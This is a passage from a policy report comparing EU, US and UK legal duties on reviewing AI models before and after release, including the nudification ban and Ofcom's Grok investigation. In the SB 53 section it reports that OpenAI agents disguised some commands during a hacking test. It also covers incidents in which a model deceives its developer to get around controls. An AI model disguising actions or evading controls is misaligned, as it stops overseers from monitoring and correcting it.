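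Developers could settle much of this by publishing, for each launch, the staff hours and computing power they used for review, the dates when testing began and ended, and the date when managers chose the launch day. If reviews are shorter because tools have improved, the number of tests should hold steady or grow while the calendar time falls. If competition is the cause, reviews should be shortest when a rival is about to launch, even when the tools haven't changed.

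A developer could also choose some launches at random and keep testing after release until the review had lasted as long as its reviews used to. If the extra months regularly exposed serious flaws, the shorter reviews would be missing too much. Finding no serious flaws would be convincing only after many launches. If the developer extended 20 reviews and found nothing serious, the true share of launches with a serious flaw that the extra tests could find might still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

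## What does the law require before release, and what after?

A company under pressure to launch can shorten its reviews, and its rivals may respond by shortening theirs. A law can set a minimum standard of review for all of them, but its effect depends on who checks the work. Under *approval*, an outside body has to agree before a product goes on sale, as a regulator does for a new medicine. Under *self-assessment*, the developer has to examine its product but decides whether to release it. Under a *reporting* duty, the developer has to tell the public or an authority what it found, or what later went wrong.

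No general-purpose AI model needs a government's approval before release in the European Union, the United States or Britain. The main rules there combine self-assessment with reporting.

| Rules | Before release | After release | Must an outsider approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report to the AI Office | Report serious incidents | No |
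| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Check the system against the Act's requirements | Monitor it and report serious incidents | For some systems |
| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Build in safeguards | Keep the safeguards working | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report critical safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with a shorter deadline | No |
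| US federal framework | Offer the model for testing, if the developer chooses | No duty | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Update the risk assessment before a significant change | Remove illegal content quickly | No |

### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by red teaming, to reduce the systemic risks, and to protect the model against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

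A *code of practice*, published in July 2025, supplies the details. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the law. A signatory defines levels of risk in advance, decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report of its results and reasoning by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases it can send an interim report first and the full one within 15 business days. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

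After release, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, so one that does little monitoring may report few incidents.

The AI Office can read the pre-release report but doesn't have to approve it. Its stronger powers apply once a model is on the market, when it can test the model itself, order new safeguards, or make the developer withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, but enforcement started only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

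### High-risk uses

The Act comes closest to requiring approval before release in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider has to manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and complete a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does this check itself. Some biometric systems and some AI in products such as medical devices need an accredited outside assessor. These rules mostly don't cover a general chatbot because they depend on the purpose for which the provider sells a system.

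None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Providers now have until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including employment, education and border control, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* had proposed the same dates.

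### The nudification ban

The same amendment banned AI "nudification" from 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

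The ban that lawmakers agreed on in May covered both tools built for undressing people and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. An image editor like Grok's therefore needs protections before it enters the EU market, but nobody has to inspect them first.

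The EU ban probably wouldn't cover every image Grok made, because an ordinary bikini picture shows neither intimate parts nor a sexual act, however humiliating it is for the person in it. X's January rule against editing real people into revealing clothing goes further than the ban on this point.

On the day the ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

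The first-day count shows that most of these sites didn't close voluntarily, but it was taken too early to show whether the ban will work. Requiring safeguards from these sites makes little sense, because undressing people is the service they sell. Authorities have to find the operators or cut off their access to customers. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools. The ban may have more effect on a company like xAI, which has other business in the EU to lose.

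### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and explains the role of outside evaluators.

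xAI published its report on Grok 4 late, which would now be illegal for a company covered by these duties. But SB 53 sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, so a developer can publish worrying results and launch anyway if its own framework allows it.

SB 53 also forbids companies from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. This gives their promises some legal force, though it may encourage them to promise less. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its rules on the most capable models would be about $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

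After release, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is one of the few legal duties that address harm a model could do before its release.

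SB 53 is narrow, however. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An over-agreeable chatbot or a flood of sexualised images falls outside that definition. Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have been a reportable incident. Most categories of reportable incident require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents disguised some commands during a test designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue over whether that category applies.

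New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version resembles SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that rule. Even under the original version, developers would have judged the risk first, and the state could have challenged their judgment afterwards.

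### Federal testing in the United States

Federal testing before release is voluntary. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026), but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether its model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

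The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The criteria cover only hacking, so a model could be dangerous in biology without qualifying. The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it without outside validation. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

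The public can't examine the arrangement either. The White House finalised the framework on 3 August but disclosed neither the document nor its metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

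The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, now renamed, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

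Six companies promised more checks in the White House accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The auditor would assess whether a company's controls work but would not decide whether the company can release a model. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

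The federal government has acted more forcefully after release than before it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. The risk of a forced suspension gives developers some reason to volunteer for testing, since a problem found privately before launch does them less harm.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

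Britain's Online Safety Act applies mainly to search services, publishers of pornography, and services where users share content with one another. A social network must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, and must update that assessment before making any significant change to the service. The duty to assess these risks took effect in March 2025, before X added image editing to the @Grok account.

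Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, contacted X on 5 January 2026 about Grok's sexualised images and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had updated its risk assessments before making significant changes, taken appropriate steps to keep illegal images from users, and removed such images quickly once it knew about them. The duty to update risk assessments applies before release, so X could have broken it even if nobody had misused the tool. However, X didn't need Ofcom's approval to launch.

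Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a law firm's summary, says Ofcom is examining whether X failed to assess the risk before it introduced or modified the Grok feature. The "Edit Image" button put an editing tool beside other people's photographs, so it would be a weak argument for X to say that the button wasn't a significant change because Grok could already edit images. X's delay in updating its separate privacy assessment suggests that the company was slow to reassess risks when its product changed, though it doesn't prove a breach of British law.

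In February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it wasn't investigating xAI. A chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the Act doesn't regulate everything it produces. The duties on illegal content apply to X when someone posts an illegal Grok image there, but they generally don't apply when someone makes the image in the separate Grok app and keeps it. Ofcom said it therefore couldn't investigate whether the standalone service had created illegal images, though it was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography.

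The Act therefore requires the social network, but not the company that built the model, to review a new image tool. Other British laws fill part of the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, is investigating how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok and whether they had appropriate safeguards. Since 6 February it has also been illegal to create or request intimate images of people without their consent, but that law applies to individual users after they have the tool.

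Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the case was still open at the latest update, on 14 October. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation about X's duties to protect children, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

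Ofcom hadn't issued a provisional decision against X. If it did, X could respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site. Ofcom hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

The investigation may already have had some effect. X announced wider restrictions on Grok two days after Ofcom opened the investigation, but newspapers and other governments were also putting pressure on the company. In October, Ofcom also opened a case against Meta over its risk assessments, described in *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026).

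### How lawsuits affect the next release

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for flaws before launch. It may also change its practices before any court rules. OpenAI announced new pre-release tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies two months after the Raine family sued it. The lawsuit may have sped up the decision to add them, but OpenAI was already researching these problems and facing bad publicity.

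Reporting duties can make lawsuits more effective. A risk assessment written before launch shows what the company knew and when, which helps a victim who has to prove carelessness. A company worried about lawsuits might prefer not to record its doubts. A legal duty to write the assessment removes some of that temptation, although the company can still write vaguely.

But lawsuits are slow, and victims may struggle to prove that a chatbot caused the harm. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the court hasn't yet decided whether OpenAI had any duty to warn the police. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so an injured person has to rely on other laws.

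A revised EU directive on product liability should soon make it easier for victims to get compensation. Software counts as a product under the directive, and people harmed by a defect don't have to prove that the maker was careless. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, including harm from faulty updates that the maker controls, but generally not humiliation alone. A company can usually defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though that would be hard to show for a fault as easy to find as the one in Grok's image editor.

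### Duties too new to measure

On 5 December 2026, the nudification ban had been in force for three days. The AI Office had been able to enforce the rules on the most capable models for four months, and SB 53 had been in force for 11 months. The RAISE Act and the EU's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. Britain's duties on illegal content had been in force for almost 21 months, but the Grok investigation had not yet produced a finding.

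A better measure of these laws than the number of safety reports is whether companies that used to publish them late, or not at all, now do so by launch day. Counting reports won't show how much the laws achieve, because OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards before any law required them. A report published on time could still describe a poor test, so researchers would also need to check whether developers found more serious flaws before release, or delayed more launches because of those flaws.

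Incident counts will also be hard to interpret. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. As with ban totals, a rise could reflect better detection rather than more incidents.

The nudification ban may be easier to evaluate, because researchers measured traffic before it began. If visits from the EU fall over the next year while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably having an effect. Researchers would also have to look for new sites and for Europeans hiding their location, since either could make the ban look more successful than it is.
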